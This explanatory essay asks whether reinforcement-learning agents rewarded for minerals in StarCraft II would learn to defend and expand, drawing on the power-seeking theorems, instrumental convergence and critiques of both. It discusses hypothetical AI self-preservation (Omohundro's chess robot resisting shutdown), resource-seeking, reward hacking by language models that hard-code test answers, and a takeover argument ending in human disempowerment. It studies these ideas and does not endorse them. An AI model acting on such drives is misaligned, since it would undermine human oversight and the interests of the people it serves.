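# Do Reinforcement Learning Agents Rewarded for Resources in Strategy Games Learn to Gather, Survive and Fight?

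## Rewards, resources and opponents in strategy games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers often test the method on strategy games, in which each player builds an economy, uses it to raise an army and tries to destroy the other side. The natural reward in such a game is a point for a win and a penalty for a loss, but a designer can reward something else, such as the minerals, gold or food that the program collects.

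Suppose that an agent, a program that learns from rewards, plays the science-fiction war game StarCraft II and receives one point for every mineral it mines, with no reward for winning and no penalty for losing. It would presumably learn to mine, but would it also defend its base when enemy soldiers arrive, or cross the map to attack? Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), predicted that almost any reward of this type would train agents that gather resources and avoid losing. His prediction is a narrow, testable version of a much broader claim, that advanced AI systems with many different goals would acquire resources and protect themselves.

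### The economy of a strategy game

To win a one-against-one game of StarCraft II, a player must gather minerals and a gas called vespene, construct production buildings, build an army and destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues list these steps in *StarCraft II*, the 2017 paper with which the AI company DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, opened the game to reinforcement learning research. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players see only the parts of the map where they have units, and they may not learn whether a decision in the opening minutes was good until the armies fight.

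The economy is a loop in which workers carry minerals to the base and the minerals pay for more workers. Minerals also pay for soldiers and the buildings that train them. The blog post *Control time is a cost* explains that players call the economic side the "macro" game. Other games have the same loop with different resources. Warcraft II, for example, has gold, wood and oil, and different units need different combinations of them.

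Minerals are useful for nearly everything. A player needs them whether the plan is to raid early or to sit behind walls for half an hour, so an observer who knew nothing of the plan could still guess that the player would mine. The enemy can reduce a player's income by killing workers, or end it by destroying every building, which also ends the game for that player. Soldiers therefore protect the economy, but the minerals spent on them can't be spent on workers.

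### Policies, returns and training

At each time step *t* the agent receives an observation of the game, *s<sub>t</sub>*. Its policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent takes one of them. The game moves on and a reward arrives. One run from start to finish, here a single match, is an episode. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, each shrunk according to its delay:

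$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a mineral that arrives 100 steps from now counts about a third as much as one that arrives now.

This looks like a technicality, but a good deal hangs on it. Imagine an agent that mines one mineral per step and could go on for ever. Its return is 1/(1 − γ). If the enemy destroys its base after *T* steps, the return falls to (1 − γ<sup>T</sup>)/(1 − γ), so the attack costs it a fraction γ<sup>T</sup> of the total. Vinyals and colleagues had their agents act about three times a second, which puts an attack 500 steps away a little under three minutes into the future. At γ = 0.99 that attack threatens 0.7 per cent of the return. At γ = 0.999 it threatens 61 per cent. The game is identical in both cases, and so is the reward, yet only the higher setting gives the agent much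 to gain from preparing. (With the enemy 30 steps away even the lower setting puts 74 per cent at stake, but by then it may be too late to train an army.)

Many game-playing agents learn by a policy gradient method. After some play, the training program compares the return that followed each action with the return the network had predicted. It then makes the action more probable if the return was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, so that a single lucky or unlucky batch of games does not ruin the policy. Vinyals and colleagues used a related method, A3C, with an added term that promotes exploration by keeping the choice of actions varied.

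The agent learns that an army protects the mines by trial and error, not by deducing it from the rules. It has to build soldiers in some of its games, more or less by accident, use them tolerably well, and receive more reward as a result. In StarCraft II, it chooses from roughly 100 million possible actions at a time, and a behaviour that would increase its reward may occur too rarely for training to strengthen it. If the agent fails to defend, defence may not have increased its reward, or the agent may never have discovered that it did.

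### What the reward counts

Vinyals and colleagues offered two rewards for the full game. The first is a win/loss reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, with 0 at every step before the end. They call it "the real reward that we care about", but it is sparse. An agent may take thousands of actions before it receives any signal, and then has to learn which of them affected the result.

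Their alternative is the Blizzard score, which human players see on the final screen and which the research version of the game reports throughout. It adds up the player's current resources, the upgrades researched, and the units and buildings alive or under construction. The agent's reward is the change in this score from one step to the next. Mining raises the score, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Buying something leaves it unchanged, because the purchase counts for as much as the minerals spent on it. The score is also not zero-sum, so two players who leave each other alone can both score highly.

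Resource rewards, which are computed from the resources an agent gathers or holds, come in several easily confused versions. The table compares two simple ones with the rewards used by Vinyals and colleagues. Each entry gives an event's immediate effect on the reward.

| Event | Win/loss reward | Minerals gathered | Change in minerals held | Change in Blizzard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker delivers minerals | none | up | up | up |
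| The agent buys a worker or soldier | none | none | down | none |
| The agent loses a building | none | none | none | down |
| The agent destroys an enemy building | none | none | none | none |
| The game ends in victory or defeat | +1 or −1 | none | none | none |

The distinction in the second row affects whether an agent hoards minerals or invests them. Suppose a worker costs *K* minerals and brings in *m* per step from the next step on. If the reward tracks minerals held, buying the worker increases the discounted return only when *m*γ/(1 − γ) exceeds *K*. A soldier brings in no minerals, so it is worth buying only if the losses it prevents make up for its full price. If the reward counts minerals gathered, spending them doesn't reduce the reward, and the agent only has to consider what else it could buy with them.

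In reward shaping, the designer still wants the agent to win but adds small intermediate rewards, perhaps for mining or for damaging the enemy, to guide it towards winning. The risk is that the agent pursues these rewards instead. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the example of chess, where the algorithm should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because it may otherwise pursue captures even if that loses the game. An agent rewarded only for resources is the extreme case. It gets no reward for winning, so mining while it loses the game is consistent with its objective.

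The opponent also shapes what an agent learns. A scripted opponent follows fixed, hand-written rules. StarCraft II includes scripted opponents at ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat by taking extra resources or seeing more of the map. Vinyals and colleagues note that these opponents play far better than random but have narrow strategies that people easily exploit. In self-play, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent changes as it learns. Either way, an agent learns to defend only if something attacks it, because spending minerals on soldiers is wasteful against an opponent that never leaves its own base.

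### Ends and means

Philosophers call a goal terminal, or final, if an agent values it for itself, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it helps to obtain something else. In AI, the idea that very different terminal goals lead to the same instrumental ones goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In a March 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play, and a reason to acquire more matter and energy,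 because they would help it play. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) writes that most goals require resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro and gave the claim the form that most later writers use. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom added qualifications that apply directly to a war game. Agents that can't easily acquire resources may find that investing in more isn't worthwhile, and the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. He also noted that even an unopposed superintelligence might leave some technology undeveloped if it had a very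 high discount rate, which is the effect of a low γ in the calculation above.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a study in decision theory, finds at least some truth in the thesis but concludes that it may have limited predictive use, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they confer without knowing the agent's final goals. In StarCraft, for example, whether a second mining base or ten more soldiers gives a player more power depends on what the player is trying to do.

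An agent can pursue something as a means without wanting it for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of people who buy plane tickets because they want to travel somewhere. Explaining the purchase doesn't require assuming that they also value the tickets themselves. The article describes two routes by which a system might come to acquire resources as a means. First, it might understand that resources help it. Second, it might obtain more resources and do better as a result, so that training strengthens whatever it did. The article judged that the programs of 2016 were far from having the advanced abilities that would naturally lead to such behaviour. The second route matters most for the agents here because policy gradient training works that way.

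For an agent whose reward counts minerals, the line between ends and means runs through the middle of the game. Mining earns reward directly. Defence, expansion and attack earn it only indirectly: defence by keeping the workers alive, expansion by opening a fresh mineral field, attack by removing a threat or taking the rival's field. It follows that an agent which mines under a resource reward has given no evidence at all for instrumental convergence. It has learned what its reward pays for. The telling behaviour is the defence and the expansion, for which it receives nothing at the time. Under a win/loss reward the roles change and mining itself becomes a means. Under the Blizzard score they blur, because every lost building takes something off the reward at once, so that an agent might protect its base for much the same reason that it mines. (All of this concerns what training pays for.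 What a trained policy values, if it values anything, is a further matter.)

### Gathering, not losing and winning

People who discuss resource rewards often speak of "playing well", and the phrase runs together three behaviours which can come apart.

Gathering is the easiest of the three behaviors to observe, because income measures it. An agent can gather very well and still lose every game. If its discount factor is low and the attack usually comes late, mining as fast as possible until its base is destroyed is close to the best way to maximize its discounted reward.

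Not losing means reaching the end of the episode without defeat. An agent may do this by fighting off attacks, staying out of reach, or facing an opponent too weak to defeat it, and the recorded result is the same in each case. Many experiments cap the length of a game and declare a tie when time runs out, so an agent can keep avoiding defeat without threatening anyone. Passive play means avoiding defeat or preserving the score without trying to win.

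An agent rewarded only for the minerals it gathers can have a reason not to win, because victory ends the episode and stops its income. If it mines one mineral per step, its discounted return is (1 − γ<sup>T</sup>)/(1 − γ) whether it wins or loses at step *T*. As long as the minerals last and its base is safe, it does better to leave its opponent alive. Attacking can still increase its return if the opponent would otherwise overrun the base or holds minerals that the agent could mine. Even then, the agent gains by crippling the opponent but loses income if it destroys the last building while there are still minerals to mine.

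## The prediction that rewarding resources produces gathering and survival

Turner based his prediction on a thought experiment. An agent learns StarCraft II by deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, and receives its entire reward when the game ends. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources that the agent holds at that moment:

$$R(\alpha) = \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \cdots + \alpha_k x_k$$

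Each *x* is the amount of one resource the agent has at the end, so resources it has spent don't count. The number in front of each *x* is that resource's weight, and the weights together form the vector α. With minerals and gas as the two resources, α = (1, 1) gives one point for every unit of either, (1, 0) counts only minerals, and (1, −1) gives a point for every unit of minerals and subtracts one for every unit of gas.

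Turner varies only α and keeps everything else fixed, including the opponent's policy and the learning regime, which includes the network architecture, learning rate and length of training. Training still involves chance, because the network starts from random values and different runs explore different actions, so Turner works with a probability. A trajectory is the sequence of game states in one match, and *T* is any set of trajectories, such as those in which the agent never loses its last building. He writes *f*(*T* | α) for the probability that training with weights α produces a policy whose play follows a trajectory in *T*. The prediction is about how *f* changes with α.

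### Three settings of the weights

If every reward weight is zero, every match gives the same reward, so training doesn't make any action more probable than another and the network stays as random as it began. Turner expects it to lose quickly against any reasonable opponent. In his account, an agent therefore survives only if something in the reward leads it to.

If the weights are all negative, the agent loses points for whatever it still holds at the end. Turner expects it to quickly learn to throw away its resources and stop collecting more. Once it holds nothing, no outcome can give it a higher reward, so training no longer favours survival over defeat.

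If at least one resource has a positive weight, Turner expects the agent to gather as much of that resource as possible and to stay alive to do so. In his account, no weight vector with a positive entry produces a trained policy that tends to die.

Turner trained no agent to check any of this. The three cases are reasoning about what training would do, and he conceded that one could have reached them without any theory. (He later rejected the picture of reward behind the exercise, though he stood by its narrow technical claims.)

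The case for this prediction is strong because it assumes little. A player who is out of the game stops gathering, whatever the weights. If defeat also wipes out the player's stock, the agent gets no reward for a lost match and more for a match it survives with some of the rewarded resource. Policy gradient training then raises the probability of the actions that led to survival. The effect is stronger when the reward comes only at the end, because an agent rewarded for each mineral as it arrives keeps the reward for everything it mined before its base fell, whereas Turner's agent would lose all of it.

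Turner leaves open two details that could weaken the case. The first is whether the final count includes minerals that were in the bank when the last building fell. If it does, the agent loses only its future income when it is defeated. The second is discounting. Suppose the agent banks one mineral per step and the game ends at step *T*. Its discounted reward is *T*γ<sup>T</sup>. At γ = 0.99, this is largest at about 100 steps, or half a minute of play, so the agent would gain from a very short game. The case is strongest with no discounting and a rule that the defeated player ends with nothing.

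Turner sketched the same experiment in Minecraft, a game of digging and building. The agent's reward depends on how much iron ore and coal are in chests within 100 blocks of its starting point after two in-game days. He predicted that an agent with a positive reward weight tends to stay alive if the learning process is good enough. The StarCraft II version omits that condition on the learning process, but surely needs it too.

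### Counting the rewards that favour survival

A miner has to stay alive to keep mining, which is clear without a theorem. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) wanted a general argument that would also cover environments too complicated to inspect in this way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives that argument for agents that play perfectly. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which the agent sees the complete state of its world, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with known probabilities. The paper leaves the reward unspecified and examines what the best policies have in common across all possible rewards.

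Their measure of power is an average. Draw a reward function at random, work out how well an optimal policy could do from state *s* onwards, and average the result over many draws:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution of reward functions, and *V*\*<sub>R</sub> is the discounted return of an optimal policy under reward *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent cannot control. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move in one step to either of two places and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With nine such places, the power is 9/10. In a strategy game, defeat is a dead end, while a living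 player can still reach many final positions.

A high average doesn't prove that most individual reward functions favour the powerful state, so the authors also count how many do. Permuting a reward function means keeping its numbers but changing which states receive them. The set of all versions produced this way is the function's orbit. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to two, and the rewards for the three states are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and the 10 is on the right in four of them. The same is true of the largest of any three different numbers, so most of the orbit favours going right.

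Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this result. If the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, then swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger side. Among all the relabelled versions of a reward function, those that favour the smaller side are therefore never a majority. In Pac-Man, a step into a neighbouring ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of lasting outcomes open. For most reward functions over the game's states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids the ghost, though few of these functions resemble the usual Pac-Man score.

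The theorem covers survival better than gathering. The proofs concern keeping options open and reaching larger sets of lasting outcomes. The claim that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, is a conjecture drawn from these results for discount factors close to 1. The paper also gives a small example in which the more powerful choice is usually wrong. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet with randomly drawn rewards the first is optimal only a third of the time. A StarCraft II player makes a similar mistake by opening a third mining base just before the game ends, because the base won't have time to replace the minerals spent on it.

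StarCraft II also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because players see only part of the map and no trained agent plays optimally. Turner and colleagues state both limits and expect the main conclusions to hold despite them.

### From perfect players to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimal play. They treat training as a procedure with a setting θ, which might be the weight vector, and an outcome that the procedure produces with some probability. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, say defeats and survivals. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single permutation φ turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*:

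$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\; f(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

Sometimes *n* different permutations do this. If the settings they produce are all allowed, and no two permutations ever lead to the same setting, the procedure is *n*-retargetable. The main theorem then holds for the orbit of every setting θ:

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}$$

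The proof is by counting. Each setting that favours *A* has *n* partners that favour *B*, and no two settings share a partner, so the orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour *B* as settings that favour *A*.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to be good at maximising anything. In Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, the game ends in death, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives under four of them. So does an agent that always picks the lowest. An agent that chooses among the outcomes at random survives two times in three. The theorem fails for an agent that walks into the ghost under every assignment, because permuting the utilities doesn't change what it does.

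The survival result also depends on rewarding the consequences of actions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose that only one of the player's five actions, moving down, avoids immediate death. If the designer's settings only change which action the agent takes first, most permutations lead it to choose one of the other four and die. If the settings change which later situation the agent reaches, most permutations lead it to move down and survive. A reward for final minerals is a reward for consequences.

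Their main example from the same game closely resembles the StarCraft II thought experiment. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets in its inventory at the end, so α has four entries. The first room holds only a key, and the agent must leave to obtain anything else. At least three times as many permutations of the weights favour leaving as favour staying, provided that all four weights are positive and the agent maximises this reward perfectly.

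For trained agents, the answer depends on the algorithm. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method from DeepMind, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the weights cannot make it go elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three further rooms. That algorithm might stay for the key when keys are worth more than swords, but swapping the two weights would make it leave to get the sword. They expect Go-Explore, a later method designed for this type of game, to be even more retargetable. They inferred all this from published results and the game's layout, and trained no agents of their own. They also suggest, but label as speculation, that more impressive algorithms will tend to be more retargetable and so produce more power-seeking agents.

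Applied to StarCraft II, the argument yields a conditional prediction. If a learning regime can produce both policies that survive and policies that don't, and the weights determine which it produces, most permutations should favour survival. A regime too weak to teach defence loses under every α, so its failure is little evidence about the theory. But a defender of the prediction could dismiss any agent that died as inadequately trained. An independent check is to train another agent with the same regime and a win/loss reward. If that agent learns to defend its base and the resource-rewarded agent does not, poor training is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

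### Which weights are plausible

The phrase "most permutations" covers less than it appears to, as a hypothetical, simplified StarCraft II with four possible endings shows. An eliminated agent finishes with no minerals and no gas, (0, 0), while a surviving agent finishes with (100, 0), (0, 100) or (100, 100). The table gives the reward for each ending under four weight vectors.

| Weights (minerals, gas) | Eliminated (0, 0) | Alive (100, 0) | Alive (0, 100) | Alive (100, 100) | Best ending |
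|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | alive, with both |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 | alive, with minerals |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −100 | 100 | 0 | alive, with gas |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −100 | −100 | −200 | eliminated |

Three of the four vectors favour survival, as one would expect from Turner's cases, but the theorem doesn't imply that ratio. Permuting a weight vector swaps the weights on minerals and gas without changing their signs. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) therefore share an orbit, and both favour survival. The vector (−1, −1) favours elimination and is alone in its orbit, because swapping two equal weights does nothing. Since no permutation turns it into a vector that favours survival, this small game is not retargetable from elimination to survival across all weights.

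The theorem's count would hold if the designer could give each of the four endings its own number, since 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different numbers put the highest on a surviving ending. But a formula in minerals and gas leaves only two numbers to choose, and it always gives elimination zero points. Turner recognised this problem, noting that real rewards depend on a few measurable features because nobody can set a separate value for each of a trillion states. In his grid-world example, rewards depend on the agent's coordinates. The left path leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and the right path leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates does not turn the left-hand set into part of the right-hand one, so the theorems give no guarantee in this case.

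The proportion comes from an assumption about which weights a designer might choose. If each of *k* weights is independently positive with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is positive is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. With even odds, this is 75 per cent for two resources and 87.5 per cent for three, such as Warcraft II's gold, wood and oil. If designers almost always penalised resources, so that *p* was 0.1, the chance would fall to 19 per cent for the same two-resource game.

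Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats all members of an orbit as equal, although designers may be more likely to choose some than others. In practice, this preference helps the StarCraft II prediction, because someone who wants to reward an agent for resources will normally give at least one of them a positive weight. The third of Turner's cases then applies directly, without any counting of permutations. The prediction becomes the safer and less surprising claim that almost any reward with a positive weight on some resource will favour staying alive to collect it.

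Even this version assumes that the agent can gather one resource without the other. If the only outcome in which the agent survived were (100, 100), weights of (1, −2) would give that outcome a reward of −100, and elimination would earn a higher reward despite the positive weight on minerals. StarCraft II avoids this problem because a player can assign workers to minerals and leave the gas alone, but the problem would remain in a game where every mine produced both.

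An agent also won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that some means would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. He argues that the first can be true without the second, because agents have several goals at once. For example, he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Turner's StarCraft II agent is unusually likely to pursue such means, since its reward contains nothing to weigh against minerals and gas. The game is therefore a good place to look for resource gathering and survival, but a poor guide to how agents with mixed goals would behave. Arguments for catastrophe also need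 to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent guarding its mineral fields wouldn't come close to establishing this, and Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish it either.

### The dispute over negative weights

One commenter objected to Turner's second case by imagining two players who each want to finish with as few resources as possible. The commenter suggested that each might still have a reason to destroy the other, to stop the rival from interfering with its efforts to get rid of resources. The commenter also recalled that in losing chess, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, the early moves are said to look like an ordinary struggle for position.

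Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent, and that a StarCraft II player doesn't need to beat anyone to reach zero. The agent can quickly turn its minerals into units, and the opponent can't force it to collect more. The commenter agreed about the standard game, in which one or two purchases use up the opening stock, but thought it too simple to support a general lesson. If the players started with enormous stocks, spending them would take time and production buildings, which a hostile rival could destroy first. The more there is to spend, the greater the reason to attack. If only the final amount counts, each player might first gather resources to cripple the other, and then spend everything in safety. Even a player alone on the map would have reason to build more infrastructure, because it allows faster spending.

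A rough calculation supports the commenter. If one building can turn 5 minerals a second into units, clearing a stock of 10,000 takes 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. Ten buildings would take 200 seconds. Buying soldiers doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because it uses up minerals. An agent with a negative weight on minerals might therefore build a large army without any plan to use it, and an observer who saw only the army could easily mistake this for an attempt at conquest.

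Whether the agent would fight depends on what happens to its resources when it is defeated. Another commenter asked whether they don't simply go to zero. If they do, as in the four-ending game above, losing is the quickest way to get rid of 10,000 minerals, and the agent should let an attack succeed. If unspent minerals still count after defeat, losing early leaves the agent with the penalty, so it has reason to protect its production buildings until it has spent every mineral. The rival's goal also matters because, as the same commenter noted, a player who wants to lose resources can get along with one who wants to gain them.

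Turner accepted that negative weights would create different incentives in some conceivable games, but said his remark was only about StarCraft II as it is. One has to examine the actual game to know what the incentives are. On infrastructure, he pointed to a second measure of power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which counts only what an agent can achieve with policies it is able to find. By the original measure, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. Production buildings increase power by the second, more practical measure because they put more opportunities within the agent's reach.

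Both sides can be right because they describe different games. StarCraft II's opening stock is small, so an agent rewarded for holding nothing can get rid of it almost at once and then has no further use for power. If the stock is huge and a rival can block the spending, controlling the rival becomes useful even to that agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* sets a similar condition, concluding that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A player who can cripple the only opponent on the map has such a chance, and can then keep, spend or throw away the minerals as the reward requires.

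## Two doubts about the prediction

Turner worked out which play would earn the most reward, then inferred that a trained agent would play that way. Some critics reject this inference because training may never produce the highest-reward play, and Turner later came to agree with much of their view. Others would accept the prediction but argue that it matters little, because an agent that mines and defends in StarCraft II is weak evidence about whether AI systems in general would pursue resources and survival as means to other ends.

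### Strategies that training never finds

A policy gradient method changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\Big]$$

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the advantage, the amount by which the return after action *a<sub>t</sub>* exceeded the return that the network had predicted. The average runs over matches that the current policy π<sub>θ</sub> plays. A strategy that never occurs in those matches adds nothing to the sum, however many minerals it would have earned. (All actions share one network, so an update may make an untried action more or less likely as a side effect, but the action's payoff has no part in that.)

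Suppose, to simplify, that one parameter alone controls how often the agent defends its base. The agent defends with probability *p*, and defending earns it Δ more reward per match. The average change to the parameter is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is a quarter if the agent defends in half its matches, but about a millionth if it defends in one match in a million. A rare strategy that earns a hundred times as much extra reward therefore still produces a far smaller average change than a modest improvement that the agent tries in half its matches.

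An untrained agent could easily start near the lower figure. To defend its base, it must build a barracks, train soldiers and keep them near its workers. If it makes each of these three decisions by chance in one match in a hundred, independently of the others, it makes all three in one match in a million. With 1,000 matches per update, a defended base would appear about once in a thousand updates. Meanwhile, the agent is learning other habits, such as spending every mineral on workers, that make it even less likely to build a barracks.

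Even an agent that tries defending may give it up. For example, an agent that only mines might gather 1,000 minerals before the enemy destroys its base, while one with a good army might survive and gather 2,000. An agent with three badly placed soldiers might gather only 900, because it spent minerals on soldiers who failed to save the base. When a mining agent tries building a few soldiers, it therefore gets a lower return than the network predicted, and the update makes it less likely to build them again. A designer can help by starting with weaker opponents or by rewarding exploration, but then the agent's survival results partly from those choices and not only from the reward for minerals.

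A critic made a more general version of this objection in an online exchange about Turner's earlier theorems. The critic thought that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop strong instrumental goals if trained on a random reward. But the critic expected that a randomly initialised network would more likely get stuck early in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves, and never represent goals. The critic said they knew almost nothing about optimal StarCraft play but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent.

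Turner answered that the theory of best play can at least rule out some behavior. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a game of chess, but he could say that Kasparov would not let him deliver checkmate in two moves. The analogy works for an agent already good enough to see the threat, but the critic doubted that training would make a StarCraft II agent that good. In later work, Turner and Tadepalli started by conceding that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Turner eventually wrote that the critic had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful.

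### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the post that contains the StarCraft II prediction, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that he had treated reward functions as the agent's goals, when their usual role is to supply the gradients that update a network. He referred readers instead to his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

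In the essay, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Suppose the training program calculates reward from a mineral counter, and some command raises the counter without any worker delivering minerals. A reward optimiser would issue the command and leave its workers idle.

Turner thinks training is unlikely to produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded actions. While an agent is learning to mine, reward therefore strengthens responses to the game, such as sending idle workers to the nearest crystals. Any thoughts the network may have about reward play no part in producing those actions, so training doesn't strengthen those thoughts. By the time the agent could understand its own training, it would already have dispositions concerned with crystals and workers, and no particular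 reason to replace them with an interest in reward.

Turner considers two arguments against his view. The first appeals to theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the best policy for a reward. He replies that if those theorems applied to people, anyone's learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict, since a drug on the other side of the world may be more rewarding than anything nearby. People avoid that addiction because they never try the drug. The guarantees depend on thorough exploration, and an AI that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

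The second argument is that training selects agents for high reward, and so selects reward optimisers. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as strongly as agents that go to the goal. The same ambiguity arises in StarCraft II. An agent rewarded for minerals might just as well have learned to keep workers busy around blue crystals, and nobody could tell which it had learned until the two goals required different actions.

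An agent trained on a mineral reward may still defend itself. If soldiers saved the mines often enough in training, the agent will build soldiers. But the fact that defence would bring in more minerals isn't enough to conclude that the agent will defend. That depends on which attacks it met in training and what it happened to do in response. An agent that learned to repel ground troops may be helpless when aircraft first appear, even though it could lose just as much reward. Turner doesn't reject instrumental convergence in the essay, and even relies on it. He argues that an intelligent agent that cares about putting rubbish in bins would avoid becoming a reward seeker, because less rubbish would then reach the bins.

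In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. A model-free agent learns how to act without learning to predict what its actions will cause. A model-based agent learns such predictions and can plan with them, so it could choose to defend without ever having done so, provided that its model correctly predicts both the attack and the soldiers' effect on it. The exploration problem becomes much less severe, though it remains because the agent also has to learn its model.

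One critic replied that the claim fails even for model-free training, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that behaves like a model-based learner. Researchers call this meta-learning. The critic's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network without memory learns to pull it. When the experimenter secretly moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until it has had much more training. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn to adapt faster if the same algorithm trains it while the levers are swapped repeatedly and it can see the rewards it has received. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, then switches to the other with no change to its parameters. It has learned to estimate when a swap has probably occurred and to choose the lever that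 now gives the reward.

The example is a good argument against inferring how a network works from the algorithm that trained it. It is less decisive against Turner's definition, because the lever task consists entirely of getting the reward, so the agent never has to choose between the task and the reward. The example also depends on training in which the source of reward keeps changing, whereas in the StarCraft II thought experiment the weights stay fixed and only the course of the match varies. A network with memory might well learn to recognise a raiding opponent and switch to defence within a match, which would support the prediction, but little in its training would teach it to follow the reward itself.

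Turner returned to the subject in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models had become notorious for cheating on programming tasks. He holds that a model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass the test, and need not be optimising for the reward signal. He conceded that reward optimisation seems more likely to him now than in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That concession hardly applies to a StarCraft II network that starts from random values, because it has had no such training.

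### How strong the thesis has to be

The other doubt concerns what anyone could conclude if the prediction came true. Thorstad approaches it through the use that people make of instrumental convergence, which is to support an argument that AI threatens humanity. He takes the argument from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
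2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps achieve nearly every goal, it is hard to find useful goals that give an agent no reason to seek power, and misaligned systems will tend to seek it. But the argument depends on the stronger version of the thesis, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. On this version, many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

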